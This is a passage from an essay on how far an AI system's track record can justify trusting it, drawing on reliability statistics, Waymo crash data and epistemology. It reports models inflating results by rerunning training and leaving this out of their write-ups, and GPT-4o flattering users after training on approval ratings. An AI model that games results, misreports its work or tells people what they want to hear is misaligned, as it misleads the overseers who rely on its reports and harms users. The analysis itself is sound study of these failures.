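Between the first row and the last, testing time grew almost twelvefold, while the expected time to failure grew less than fourfold. The faults that cause frequent failures show up first, so engineers remove them first. The remaining faults are harder to find, and removing them helps less. In some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in roughly 5,000 years of running. A repair can also introduce a new fault, and the only way to be confident that it hasn't is to run the program for a long time again.

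Littlewood and Strigini conclude that if engineers built an ultra-reliable system, they wouldn't know it until after "a very great deal of operational use". Better statistical methods wouldn't help, because the evidence doesn't exist yet. They accept that some complex products have proved reliable through extensive use. The Bell telephone switches in the United States, of which there were very many, reportedly met a limit of three minutes' downtime a year until a large outage on 15 January 1990.

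They advise designing systems so that the software doesn't need to be that reliable. British nuclear guidelines of the time assumed that safety-critical software would fail at least once in 10,000 demands, however well it had performed, and plants also relied on separate protection. Most advice from AI systems doesn't need aircraft-grade reliability. If one serious error in 1,000 prescriptions is tolerable because a pharmacist catches most of them, 3,000 independent cases without a serious error would be enough, and a large hospital could easily collect that many.

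### Assuming the worst about the starting point

The flat prior is convenient, but hardly anyone believes that all failure rates are equally likely, and most people couldn't write down a full prior. In conservative Bayesian inference, which Peter Bishop and colleagues introduced in 2011, the assessor states only a few beliefs that the evidence supports. Out of all the priors that fit those beliefs, the assessor then uses the one that gives the least confidence in the system.

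Salako and Zhao (2022), in *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests*, give an example. An assessor needs a safety system to fail on no more than 1 in 10,000 demands. Before testing, she is 75% confident that it does ten times better than that, failing on at most 1 in 100,000, and she has no firm view about the rest. The worst prior puts the whole 75% at exactly 1 in 100,000. It puts the other 25% just above 1 in 10,000, because a system that barely misses the target is the hardest kind of bad system to catch. After *n* independent successes, her confidence should be at least

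0.75 × 0.99999ⁿ ÷ (0.75 × 0.99999ⁿ + 0.25 × 0.9999ⁿ)

That comes to 88% after 10,000 successes and 98% after 30,000.

Assuming less about the prior can greatly increase the number of good outcomes needed. In *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, Salako and Muhammad (2025) calculated how many flawless demands it takes to be 99% sure that the next 46 will also be flawless. With a flat prior the answer is 4,602, almost exactly what *t*/(*t* + *s*) gives. They then kept only the probabilities that the flat prior assigns to three ranges of failure rate, which are below 1 in 1,000,000, between that and 1 in 10,000, and above 1 in 10,000. The worst prior with those same three probabilities requires 46,861 flawless demands.

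A single failure raises the total to 9,229 under the flat prior and 52,320 under the worst one. Under some priors, no number of later successes can establish the claim after one failure. Salako and Muhammad don't consider this too cautious. They think it shows that the assessor's stated beliefs were too weak to rule out a bad system. That seems right, but the tenfold increase is specific to a flat prior that puts 99.99% of its weight on failure rates worse than 1 in 10,000. An assessor with better evidence would start with a different prior.

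### When good outcomes come in streaks

These figures all assume independent cases. In *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (2022), Salako and Zhao drop that assumption by adding a second unknown, the probability that one failure is followed immediately by another. The cases are independent if that probability equals the overall failure rate, and successes and failures come in long streaks if it is close to 1.

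In the extreme case, all the tests fall within a single streak of successes or failures. A system that fails on 1 in 10,000 demands in the long run then has a 99.99% chance of passing every test, whether there are ten or ten million, so the assessor learns nothing from running more.

She doesn't have to believe in such streaks for them to matter. Suppose that the assessor with the 75% confidence also has a 5% suspicion that outcomes come in streaks. Her least justified confidence changes like this:

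| Successes, no failures | If she is sure the cases are independent | With a 5% suspicion of streaks |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 88% | 85% |
| 30,000 | 98% | 90% |
| 100,000 | over 99.9% | 85% |
| 500,000 | over 99.9% | 9% |

Confidence falls sharply as successes accumulate because even the good system in this example fails once in 100,000 demands, so it would probably have failed by the half-millionth. A perfect run that long fits the streak explanation better. For instance, the test cases may all have been easy, or the people checking may have missed the failures.

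The collapse in confidence comes partly from assuming the worst. If the assessor were 75% confident that the system never fails, her confidence would level off at about 94% instead of falling. Hardly anyone could claim that for an AI system, but an assessor could reasonably think its failure rate might be much lower than 1 in 100,000, which would delay the fall. A conclusion that depends less on the worst-case assumption is that, past a certain point, further successes can't show whether the system is good or the test is bad.

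A few failures can make a track record more convincing. Salako and Zhao show that once some have occurred, the most extreme streaks are no longer possible, and a long run of later successes can push confidence towards certainty. A perfect record can also be suspect, because if half a million recommendations had produced no recorded harm to any patient, the most likely explanation would be that nobody was recording harm.

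### A billion uses of one system

Popular AI systems handle an enormous number of requests, but all of them run on the same software. If it fails to flag an interaction between two drugs, it may do so for every patient who takes both. A billion uses without a failure may therefore not be enough to show that the failure rate is below three in a billion.

Survey statisticians have a formula for this kind of problem. Suppose that each outcome has variance *v* and that every pair of outcomes has correlation *r*. The average of *n* outcomes then has variance (*v*/*n*) × (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*). That is as imprecise as an average of

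*n*/(1 + (*n* − 1)*r*)

independent outcomes. With a correlation of only 0.001, a million cases carry about as much information as 1,000 independent ones. A billion cases also carry about as much as 1,000, because the formula can never exceed 1/*r*. Feeding 1,000 into the rule of three gives a limit of 0.3%, or a million times weaker than three in a billion.

This is only a rough guide, because real cases aren't all equally correlated and nobody knows *r* in advance. The formula also describes how precisely people know an average. For rare failures, the situation may be worse than it suggests, as the example of the streaks shows.

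A good objection to using it at all is that if a system stays the same, and its past cases are a random sample of the kind it will meet later, then the cases are independent given its failure rate. A billion of them would then be enough to estimate that rate precisely. Similarly, a pollster who interviews people at random doesn't have to worry that they all live in the same country.

The objection is correct about the average over an unchanging stream of questions, but people rarely need that average. Suppose the system gives dangerous advice to patients who take a certain new antifungal drug. Before the drug goes on sale, none of the billion uses tests this flaw. Afterward, the failures arrive together. For predicting next year's failures, last year's billion uses are in some ways closer to one observation than to a billion separate ones. Usage also clusters around common questions, so a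 huge total may contain very few cases like the one at hand.

Two AI systems that agree about a blood thinner provide less evidence than two independent opinions, because their failures are not independent. Littlewood and Strigini discuss experiments in which separate teams wrote programs for the same task. Combining the programs improved reliability, but by much less than it would have if they had failed independently. Some inputs are hard, so when one program fails on an input, the others are more likely to fail on it too.

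### Two hundred villages

The same arithmetic also makes the track records of traditions less impressive. Suppose 200 villages have prepared a poisonous root for 20 generations, with no outbreak of poisoning. That gives 4,000 village-generations, but their outcomes are correlated because the villages descend from a few early settlements and share most of the recipe, and each generation copies the one before. If the correlation is 0.05, the 4,000 carry about as much information as 20 independent trials. By the rule of three, that is enough to rule out only a rate of outbreaks above roughly 15% per village per generation.

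If the correlation is 0.001 instead, the villages count as about 800 trials and the billion uses of the AI system as about 1,000. The enormous difference in raw numbers almost disappears, and the result depends nearly entirely on *r*.

It seems impossible to say in general whether outcomes are less correlated across the villages or across the AI system's users. The villages have changed the recipe in different directions, and they have different soils, droughts and supplies of fish, so a mistake in one village need not occur in the next. Every user gets the same AI system, but the users vary far more than the inhabitants of one river valley. The count of 200 villages also excludes any that died out or gave up the root, which makes the tradition's record look better than it was.

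A trial of the root also lasts much longer than a trial of the AI system. In one village-generation, a few hundred people eat the root for decades, which is long enough for konzo to appear. Each use of the AI system is a single answer, and somebody may count it as a success before its consequences appear.

### Driverless cars

Driverless cars provide the best case for premise 3. In 2016 Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock, of the research organization RAND, calculated how far these cars would have to drive to show that they were at least as safe as human drivers. They used the American traffic death rate for 2013, which Salako and Zhao give as 1.09 per 100 million miles. Dividing 3 by that rate gives the distance the cars would have to drive without a death to show this with 95% confidence, which is about 275 million miles. A hundred test cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would take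 twelve and a half years to cover that distance.

A fleet as safe as human drivers would average three deaths over that distance, so it would have only a 5% chance of passing the test. Even a fleet ten times safer would fail about a quarter of the time. One death would raise the required distance to about 435 million miles.

By the end of June 2026, Waymo, Alphabet's driverless taxi company, had covered 271.3 million miles without a human driver, almost exactly the RAND distance. It still doesn't publish a separate comparison for deaths, because it considers the mileage too small for a statistically significant result in the areas where it drives. Its record on more common harms is already strong. Waymo reports 95% fewer crashes with a serious injury or death than human drivers would have had over the same distance, which works out to about 3 crashes instead of an expected 58. Chance still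 matters with so few crashes. A count of three is compatible with a true average of about 0.6 to 8.8, so the 95% interval for the reduction is roughly 85% to 99%, assuming the human figure is exact. For crashes with any injury, the reduction is 82%, with an interval of about 79% to 85%.

In three cities Waymo had no serious-injury crashes at all, and its website lists the reduction in each as 100%. The rule of three shows how different those three results are:

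| City | Miles driven (millions) | Highest plausible Waymo rate, per million miles | Human rate, per million miles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Los Angeles | 67.1 | 0.04 | 0.15 |
| Austin | 21.1 | 0.14 | 0.17 |
| Atlanta | 8.6 | 0.35 | 0.22 |

By this measure, the cars are clearly safer than human drivers in Los Angeles and only just meet the standard in Austin. In Atlanta, human drivers would be expected to have about two serious crashes over the same distance, and a fleet no safer than those drivers would have had none about 15% of the time.

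More miles have mainly narrowed the intervals and made it possible to study rarer harms. According to *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026), an earlier comparison by Waymo's researchers found an 80% reduction in injury crashes with only 7.1 million miles of data. The estimate has changed by two percentage points with almost forty times the mileage.

### What the critics say about Waymo's figures

Waymo makes these comparisons itself, so outside studies matter. *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026) is one such study, done for the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a nonprofit that car insurers fund. Companies must report even trivial bumps involving driverless cars, whereas people often don't call the police about minor crashes. To adjust for this, the researchers read the description of each driverless crash and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported it.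 Counting only the crashes that met this test, Waymo's crash rate was 68% below that of human drivers in the same areas and years. TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) gives the rates as 1.28 crashes per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for human drivers.

Waymo's crash rate relative to human drivers varied a good deal by city. ABC7 San Francisco's *Study finds lower crash rate for Waymo vehicles in San Francisco* (2026) reports reductions of 76% in Phoenix and 71% in Los Angeles, but only 35% in San Francisco. Benzinga's *Waymo Robotaxis Crashed 68% Less Than Human Drivers in Three Major Cities* (2026) reports that Waymo's rate in Austin was higher than that of human drivers. The study covered about 50 million miles up to the end of 2024. Waymo's later figures for Austin show 84% fewer injury crashes, but they cover a different kind of crash and a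 different period, so they don't refute the earlier result.

The crash rate for human drivers is less certain than the rate for driverless cars. Waymo raises the human rate to allow for the estimated 32% of injury crashes that people don't report to the police, and it acknowledges that this national estimate may not fit its cities. Without that correction, the reduction in injury crashes would still be about 74%. Insurance claims provide a check that doesn't depend on police reports. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) describes a study of 25.3 million miles that found 92% fewer injury claims for Waymo than for drivers in general, and 90% fewer than for drivers of the newest cars. The newness of Waymo's vehicles therefore explains little of the difference.

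The record has other limits. Analysts complain that the cars drive only on urban roads the company has mapped beforehand (Quartz, 2026). Waymo's comparison leaves out freeways, and its cities get hardly any snow. The human average also includes drunk and distracted drivers, so beating it doesn't show that the cars are safer than a sober, attentive driver. Waymo says it lacks the mileage data to compare its cars with such drivers. Waymo also pools the miles from all its software releases, including those it has since replaced.

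The cars improve on human drivers much more in some types of crash than in others. They had 15 injury crashes with other vehicles at intersections, where human drivers would have had 404. For rear-end collisions, the figures were 88 and 169. Teoh and colleagues found that the cars rarely hit the vehicle in front, and that in most of the remaining rear-end collisions another driver hit them.

The main result still holds. Different researchers, using police reports, federal crash reports and insurance claims, all found that Waymo's cars crash substantially less than human drivers on the streets where they operate.

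### Why miles could stand in for years

An American who drives 13,500 miles a year would need about 20,000 years to cover the distance Waymo's cars have driven. Waymo covered it in a few years by running many cars at once. This works because a crash follows a driving mistake within seconds, so a thousand cars driving for a day provide about as much evidence as one car driving for a thousand days. Federal rules require the company to report every crash in which an airbag goes off or someone alleges an injury, so outsiders can count them. Human drivers on the same streets provide the baseline for judging whether Waymo's roughly 180 injury crashes were many or few.

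All the cars run the same software, so their miles aren't fully independent. But sharing software also makes flaws easier to discover, because a fault that causes one crash will soon cause others. The exception is a fault that appears only in conditions the fleet hasn't driven in, such as heavy snow.

The clinic is in a much worse position, and the 300 perfect cases were unrealistic. Some patients on blood thinners bleed even when the doctor chose the right drug. They may bleed months later and go to another hospital that never tells the clinic. Suppose 2% of patients have a serious bleed within a year under ordinary care, and the AI system's choices would raise this to 3%. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference, researchers would need about 3,800 patients in each of two groups, one following the system and one not. With enough hospitals, they could enrol all the patients in a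 week, but they would still have to wait a year for the results.

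## Whether the outcomes are scored correctly

When the trial's year is up, someone still has to find out which patients bled. The rule of three assumes that this person misses nothing. Suppose instead that the clinic learns of only a fraction *s* of the system's failures. A clean run of *n* cases then limits only the rate of failures that the clinic notices, which is *p* × *s*. The limit on the real failure rate becomes

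*p* ≈ 3/(*n* × *s*)

If the clinic hears about every bleed, 300 clean cases put the limit at 1%. If it hears about one in five, the limit is 5%. If it hears about none, there is no limit, and the record would look just as clean after three million patients. Since the doctor can't learn *s* from a clean record, she has to know how the scoring works before she can use premise 4.

### How a novice can judge an expert

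Patients can seldom do the scoring themselves, because judging medical advice seems to take medical knowledge. In *Experts*, Goldman (2001) asks how a layperson can reasonably choose between experts who disagree. He considers the experts' arguments, credentials and biases, and how many other experts agree with them, and suggests that past track records may be the best evidence. But to use a track record, a layperson has to tell which of the expert's past answers were right, and that seems to take the same knowledge she needs the expert for.

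Goldman's solution is that a layperson may be unable to check a claim at one time but able to check it easily at another. His example is the statement that there will be an eclipse of the sun in Santa Fe, New Mexico, on April 22, 2130. Ordinary people could only guess whether this was true when he wrote, but anyone on the street in Santa Fe will know on the day. If someone's claims of this kind keep turning out right, laypeople can infer that she has some special knowledge or method, even if they never learn what it is.

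The inference is stronger when a guess would probably have failed. A diviner who predicts the sex of unborn children is right half the time by luck, but hardly anyone would guess the date of an eclipse. Goldman thinks medicine is like eclipse prediction, because a doctor has to pick one drug out of tens of thousands. He slightly overstates the similarity, since many illnesses clear up with any drug or with none. He does say that laypeople can watch a treated patient recover "faster than untreated systems do", but unlike checking an eclipse prediction, that requires untreated patients for comparison, and people in the age of bloodletting had few of those.

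Goldman admits that laypeople can only occasionally find out an expert's record. A juror, for example, can't leave the courtroom to investigate the expert witnesses. Like the juror, most users of an AI system have to accept a record that someone else compiled, often the company that sells the system. Goldman cites a 1999 study of published research on new cancer drugs. It found that 38% of the reports sponsored by nonprofits reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those sponsored by drug companies. Part of the gap may exist because companies pay for studies of drugs they already expect to do well. Even so, a doctor who read only the companies' reports would have been too optimistic about the drugs.

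### A gauge that checks itself

Thomas Reid thought it ridiculous to try to find out whether a man is honest by asking him. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Circularity* uses his remark to introduce a problem that the philosopher William Alston named. An argument is epistemically circular if it defends a source of belief with premises from that same source.

Alston's main example in *Epistemic Circularity* (1986) is sense perception. He supposes that you see a goldfinch outside the kitchen window and he wants to check whether you are right. He can go and look, but then he is relying on perception to test perception. A photograph doesn't help, because someone has to look at it. If we checked a large sample of perceptual beliefs and found that 97% of them were true, we would still have used our senses to check them. Alston calls a source "basic" if every otherwise good argument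 for its reliability has to draw on the source itself.

He doesn't think this makes the argument worthless. If perception is reliable, and if people can have justified beliefs from a source before they know it is reliable, then the premises are justified and so is the conclusion. But he later conceded that one could say the same of gazing into a crystal ball, since if the ball is reliable, its own record will show that it is. Such an argument can't help anyone tell good sources from bad ones, which is what people usually want when they ask about reliability.

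Jonathan Vogel turned this into an objection to reliabilism, the view that a belief is justified if a reliable process produces it. Roxanne's car has a reliable fuel gauge, but she has no idea whether it is reliable. When it reads "full", she believes that the tank is full, and she notes that the gauge read "full" and the tank was full. She does this day after day without ever looking in the tank, then concludes from the long series of matches that the gauge is reliable. Vogel calls this procedure bootstrapping. Reliabilism seems to justify each step, yet Roxanne has learned nothing about whether the gauge is reliable.

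If Roxanne's gauge were broken and always read "full", she would record the same perfect series of matches. Her test can't catch a failure, so *s* is zero and more readings wouldn't help. If she measured how much fuel it took to fill the tank, she could find out within a week whether the gauge was accurate.

This is a reason to keep the words "someone has shown" in premise 1. Under the simplest version of reliabilism, Roxanne may trust her gauge and may even conclude from its own readings that it is reliable. The philosopher Stewart Cohen objects to any theory that lets a source give people knowledge before they know that the source is reliable, because it makes such conclusions too easy to reach. If people had to establish the reliability of every source first, including their own eyes and memory, they could never begin. But an AI system isn't a basic source in Alston's sense. People can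 examine patients, run laboratory tests and count deaths without consulting it, so they can demand independent evidence of its reliability with little difficulty.

A clinic could still end up bootstrapping without noticing if it has the AI system read the follow-up notes and mark each prescription as a success or a failure. If the system doesn't recognize black stools as a sign of bleeding, it may choose the wrong drug for a patient who has them and then, for the same reason, mark that choice as a success.

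### Models that report on their own work

The clinic might use a second AI system as the grader. This would help only if the grader is more likely to agree with the first system when that system is right than when it is wrong. Goldman makes the same point about gurus and their followers. If a follower believes whatever the guru believes, his agreement adds no evidence, however reliable the guru is. The same is true if he agrees 80% of the time but is just as likely to agree when the guru is wrong as when the guru is right.

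In terms of odds, a grader's approval multiplies the odds that an answer is right by

*P*(approval | right answer) ÷ *P*(approval | wrong answer)

Suppose a system is right nine times out of ten, so the odds that any given answer is right are 9 to 1. A grader with much the same training might approve 95% of the right answers and 90% of the wrong ones. Its approval would raise the odds only to 9.5 to 1, a probability of about 90.5%. A grader that approved 95% of the right answers and 20% of the wrong ones would raise the probability to about 98%. Both graders recognize right answers equally well, but the second is more useful because it approves far fewer wrong ones.

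Models' reports on their own work can also mislead people. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test in which the research group Epoch AI asked two models, Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, to invent a new technique for the later stages of training an AI model. Each model had 3,000 hours of computing time on specialized chips and no internet access. Epoch then compared their results with those of Self-Distillation Policy Optimization, a recent technique by human researchers that neither model had seen.

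Both models struggled to make progress and began repeating nearly identical training runs. Scores vary by chance from run to run, so picking the best of several can make a useless method look good. If a method changes nothing and the scores follow a bell curve, the best of ten runs will on average be about 1.5 standard deviations above the mean. The transcripts show that both models recognized that the reruns would inflate their scores. Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints", meaning saved versions of the trained model. Its write-up mentioned them only in passing and only for some measures, while Sol's left them out.

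On a generous assessment, Sol's method achieved 35% of the human technique's gains. Owen and Bye reduced this to 15% after excluding the reruns and accounting for how much the method slowed training. Fable 5's method achieved no real improvement. Both models' write-ups also described the methods as more original than they were, though the models' own reasoning showed where the ideas came from. Owen and Bye say the write-ups were not directly untrue, and they can't tell how much the models were cheating and how much they were confused.

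The omissions matter more for scoring than the motive does. A reader with only the write-ups could easily have counted two successes. Epoch's staff avoided this mistake because they had the transcripts and a human result for comparison, but they still had to check every claim by hand. *How Far Are We From True Auto-Research?* (2026) similarly concludes that the Stanford Agentic Reviewer, an automated reviewer of research papers, "cannot be trusted in isolation".

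The clinic could still use an AI grader. Goldman points out that once laypeople have verified a few experts directly, those experts can vouch for others. Similarly, the clinic could have physicians score 500 randomly chosen cases without seeing the grader's marks, and measure how many failures the grader missed. If it missed a tenth, the clinic could let it score the remaining cases and adjust the failure count for those it would be expected to miss. The record would then depend on the physicians' scores, and they would need to score a new sample whenever the cases changed much.

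### Satisfied customers

A record can mislead even if every outcome in it is correct. In *How Feedback Biases Give Ineffective Medical Treatments a Good Reputation*, de Barra, Eriksson and Strimling (2014) found that online reviews greatly exaggerated how well one popular diet worked, even though anyone with a bathroom scale can measure whether a diet has worked.

They downloaded the 1,359 Amazon reviews of the Atkins diet book posted by November 2012. Of these, 587 gave both a change in weight and the time it had taken. They compared these with three clinical trials in which participants received the same book. They had individual results from one trial, which had randomly assigned 77 of its 311 overweight women to the Atkins diet. Those 77 women met a dietitian every week for eight weeks.

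After about six months, 93% of the reviewers (64 of 69) reported losing at least 10 kilograms, but only 27% of the trial participants (19 of 71) had lost that much. The average loss was about 25 kilograms in the reviews and 7 in the trials. At a year, the averages were about 20 and 5 kilograms.

If the two groups were otherwise alike, a dieter who lost 10 kilograms must have been about 35 times as likely to post a review as one who didn't. The groups probably differed somewhat, since the reviewers may have been heavier to begin with, and someone who reviews six months of a diet has usually stuck to it that long. But the women in the trial had a dietitian's help, which should have narrowed the gap. Fake reviews don't seem to explain it either. They should cluster around the release of a new edition, but de Barra and colleagues found a gap of similar size in each of ten periods from 1996 to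 2012.

In a further experiment, people saw two diets, one with ordinary Amazon reviews and one with reviews chosen and edited to match the trial results. They tended to choose the one with ordinary reviews. Useless cures can therefore gain a good reputation even when everyone who describes them is honest.

A thousand more reviews would not have helped, because they would have come from the same kind of people. AI companies' ratings also come from users who choose to give them, usually within moments of the answer. A patient who has just read reassuring advice about her pills has good reason to be pleased with it. If she bleeds three months later, she is unlikely to go back and change her rating.

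### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

In April 2025 OpenAI relied on signals of this kind when it updated GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, and the new version flattered people. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), it also validated doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week at the time.

OpenAI's standard tests of the update's ability and behaviour generally gave good results. The company also ran an A/B test, giving the new version to a small number of users and comparing their ratings, preferences and usage with those of other users. The users who received it seemed to like it. None of OpenAI's pre-release tests measured sycophancy, the tendency to tell people what they want to hear. Some of its expert testers said that the model's behaviour felt slightly off, though they were more concerned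 about tone and style. OpenAI gave the good results more weight than the testers' unease and released the update, a decision it later called "the wrong call".

The ratings had also influenced the training. OpenAI trains its models partly by rewarding answers that score well on various signals, and for this update it added one based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It believes that this and other changes, each of which had looked beneficial alone, together weakened the main signal that kept sycophancy in check. In its shorter first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI says that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback".

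Thumbs-up ratings were thus part of both the training and the test. Users are separate from the model and can dislike what it writes, so this isn't quite bootstrapping. But once a company trains a model to win users' approval, that approval is much weaker evidence that its answers are good. The model can get higher ratings by pleasing users in ways that harm them, and the ratings won't measure the harm.

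OpenAI corrected the problem quickly. It began releasing the update on Thursday, April 24, and finished on Friday. It monitored early use over the next two days, while many users complained that ChatGPT flattered them and even supported delusions (VentureBeat, 2025). By Sunday OpenAI could see that something was wrong, and late that night it changed the model's system prompt to reduce the harm. On Monday it began restoring the earlier version, which took about 24 hours.

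OpenAI could correct the fault in five days, faster than any village could have corrected a bad recipe, because it controlled every copy of the system and the fault was easy to see. People who had asked about a silly business plan could see the extravagant praise and post it for others to laugh at. If the same training had made the model slightly too reassuring about chest pain, the answers would have looked normal, and probably no one would have noticed over a weekend.

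### Answers that need no record

Some questions don't require a track record. In November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed. He found it with the company's AI, Claude, as Understanding AI (2026) reported in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*. The proof was written in 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. The communities that maintain Lean and its mathematical library, Mathlib, certified it as correct the next day after several independent checks, as they report in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

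Hardly anyone could follow a proof of that length, but people can accept it without relying on Claude's reputation. They rely instead on Lean's checking program and on mathematicians who have confirmed that the formal statement really is the Riemann hypothesis. The proof would be just as correct if Claude had failed in its previous thousand attempts. Many simpler answers can also be checked without knowing the system's track record. If an AI system suggests a password that someone has forgotten, they can type it in to see whether it works.

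A track record is most useful for answers that people can check only later, such as a forecast of Thursday's weather or the choice of a blood thinner. Once it is known what the weather was or whether the patient bled, the next person can consult the result before deciding. Goldman's eclipse example works the same way, but over a longer period.

With other questions, it may never become clear whether the advice was good. If a woman asks an AI system whether to leave her husband and follows its advice, she may be happy or miserable ten years later, but she can't compare her life with the one she would have had otherwise. Advice on how to raise a child or what a dying parent would have wanted has much the same problem. OpenAI wrote after the GPT-4o episode that many people had begun to use ChatGPT for deeply personal advice, which it had not seen as much even a year earlier.

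### From checkable questions to uncheckable ones

A system's ability to help prove the Riemann hypothesis is some reason to trust it about a marriage. In Goldman's example, a layperson infers from an astronomer's correct predictions that the astronomer has knowledge and a method, and it would be strange if these worked only on the predictions that somebody later checked. A doctor who is usually right about the illnesses that a blood test can confirm is probably better than average at diagnosing others too.

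The inference works for the doctor because she learned to diagnose both groups of illnesses in much the same way. An AI system may have learned to answer checkable and uncheckable questions differently. A company can reward the model for being right when it can check the answer, but otherwise it has to reward something else, such as readers' approval. The same general training method could then make a model excellent at proofs and excellent at giving marriage advice that sounds wise. Its success with proofs would be little evidence that its marriage advice is good, because the training rewarded different things.

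Evidence from research tasks gives some support to this doubt. AI as Normal Technology's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* observes that AI agents now make progress on research tasks where success is easy to verify, but that such tests cover only narrow tasks. Epoch AI also tried six models, including the two that lead its general index of AI capabilities, on real work from its own office. Kelly Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, reports that none of them met the standard Epoch expects of an employee. These results may only show that open-ended work is harder. They also come from tasks that people could score with enough effort, so they are not direct evidence about questions that nobody can score.

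A better test would use questions whose answers the experimenters can check but the system and its usual graders can't. Epoch's research task came close, because the staff already knew how well the human technique worked and the models didn't. Similar tests could use medical cases whose true diagnosis emerged only at autopsy, or disputes that a newly opened archive has settled. If the system did about as well on these as on questions it expected people to check, its track record would be some evidence of how well it does on questions people can't check. The test questions should also look like ordinary use, because good conduct is weaker evidence if the system can tell it is being observed.

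Researchers can sometimes replace a question that seems uncheckable with one they can check. Nobody will ever know whether this patient would have bled on the other pill, but researchers can find out whether patients who follow the system's choices bleed less often than patients who don't. If they do, that is a good enough reason for her to follow them. This approach is much less useful to the woman who asked about her husband. Researchers could randomly assign a thousand couples to get the system's advice and count the divorces, but they would first have to decide whether a divorce is a failure.

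## Silent updates and whose record it is

Suppose physicians at the clinic have followed up all 300 patients properly, and every choice of blood thinner did turn out well. The recommendations came over a year from a product whose name stayed the same. But during that year the provider replaced the model, and later connected the new model to a different drug database. The present model made 60 of the recommendations, and only 20 of those with the present database. The rule of three gives very different limits depending on which outcomes the doctor counts:

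| Outcomes the doctor counts | Number, all good | Highest plausible failure rate |
|---|---|---|
| Everything under the product's name | 300 | 1% |
| The present model | 60 | 5% |
| The present model with the present database | 20 | 15% |

Under premise 5, the record has to belong to the system answering now. Taken strictly, that leaves the doctor with 20 outcomes, too few to rule out a failure rate of one in ten. If neither change affected how well the system chooses blood thinners, she could use all 300. She could even count the company's other products, reasoning that a company with ten good products will probably make a good eleventh.

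### The generality problem

Philosophers call this difficulty the generality problem. *The Generality Problem for Reliabilism* (Conee and Feldman 1998) describes a woman, Smith, who looks out of her window on a sunny afternoon and sees a maple tree. Her belief that there is a maple nearby is clearly justified, and a reliabilist would say this is because a reliable process produced it. But the events in her eyes and brain happened only once, so they have no success rate. Only a type of process can have one, and what Smith did belongs to many types. She formed a belief by sight, which is fairly reliable. She recognized a maple by its leaves, which is more reliable. Because she was looking through a pane of glass, she also identified the species of a tree behind a solid obstruction, which people generally do badly.

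*The Temporal Generality Problem* (Weatherson 2012) gives a shorter example. Someone reads in *The Onion*, a satirical newspaper, that Barack Obama is the president, and believes it. Believing newspapers is a reliable habit, but believing *The Onion* is very unreliable.

Conee and Feldman argue that reliabilism is "radically incomplete" until its defenders say which type counts. They want a general principle for choosing it, because anyone can pick a convenient type case by case. They compare picking types that way to explaining horse races by saying that horses of "the suitable type" win, then looking at the winners to decide which traits are suitable. After reviewing proposals based on common sense, psychology and context, they conclude that the problem looks insoluble. According to PhilArchive's overview, it remains unsettled whether any proposed solution works. Conee (2013), in *The specificity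 of the generality problem*, also disputes Michael Bishop's claim that every theory of justification needs a solution. Even if Conee is right, anyone who relies on a success rate has to decide which cases to count.

*Grounding Without Corrective Control* (2026) applies the problem to language models. One can describe the process behind an answer by the model's original training, by later training on human feedback, or by the search tools and instructions around it, and each description covers different past cases. The paper holds that people must settle on a description beforehand. A careful reliabilist might choose "answering with the help of retrieved documents, given these records, these tools and these checks". Otherwise, a company could change the description to suit the results, advertising its product's five good years and then blaming last month's error on a version it has since replaced.

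The choice of past questions matters as much as the choice of system. Buijsman (2023), in *Over What Range Should Reliabilists Measure Reliability?*, points out that image-recognition programs often score above 90% on test pictures but would do terribly if tested on all possible pictures. In one experiment he cites, a program recognized vehicles in their usual positions but got 97% of the possible poses wrong, mistaking an overturned school bus for a snowplow, for example. He proposes measuring reliability over inputs similar to the one at hand, and over beliefs with similar content.

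A system's track record can stop being a good guide to its performance even if the system never changes. Buijsman describes programs that predicted demand for goods accurately until the Covid-19 pandemic, when people suddenly bought far more hand gel and face masks. The change in customers' behavior also caused failures in fraud detectors that treated a sudden purchase of garden equipment as suspicious. Developers often update a system because the world no longer matches its training data, so a user who insists on the old version to preserve its record may get worse advice.

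The doctor needs to divide the record at each change that could plausibly affect the failure rate for her kind of question, such as a new drug database but not a new colour scheme on the login page. She can do this without a general solution to the generality problem, but only if she knows what changed and when.

### Where a system can change

Abraham and Bucknall (2026), in *Silent Updates*, sort changes into three layers:

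- *Model layer:* the provider changes the model's weights, the numbers it learned in training. This may involve further training, or quantization, which stores the numbers less precisely so that the model is cheaper to run.
- *System layer:* the provider changes something around the model, such as its instructions, safety filters, search tools, routing, or the amount of computation it may spend on an answer.
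- *Surface layer:* people reach the system by different routes and get different behaviour. A company's public chatbot may differ from its API, the interface through which other companies' software sends questions to the model. The provider may also swap the model in the middle of a conversation.

A *snapshot* is a version of a model that does not change after release. An *alias* is a lasting model name that the provider can point at a new snapshot. A customer who requests a snapshot avoids most changes in the model layer, while one who requests an alias may get a different model from one month to the next. The system layer can still change in either case. OpenAI first tried to curb GPT-4o's flattery by rewriting the model's instructions, which could change its answers without changing its weights.

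*Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026) gives an example of a capable model going wrong because of the system around it. A maintenance assistant retrieves an outdated procedure, the model presents it as current, and a technician follows it. Someone examining each part separately might find nothing broken. Similarly, the clinic's model could reason about blood thinners exactly as it did last year and still recommend the wrong one, because the new database omits an interaction that the old one listed.

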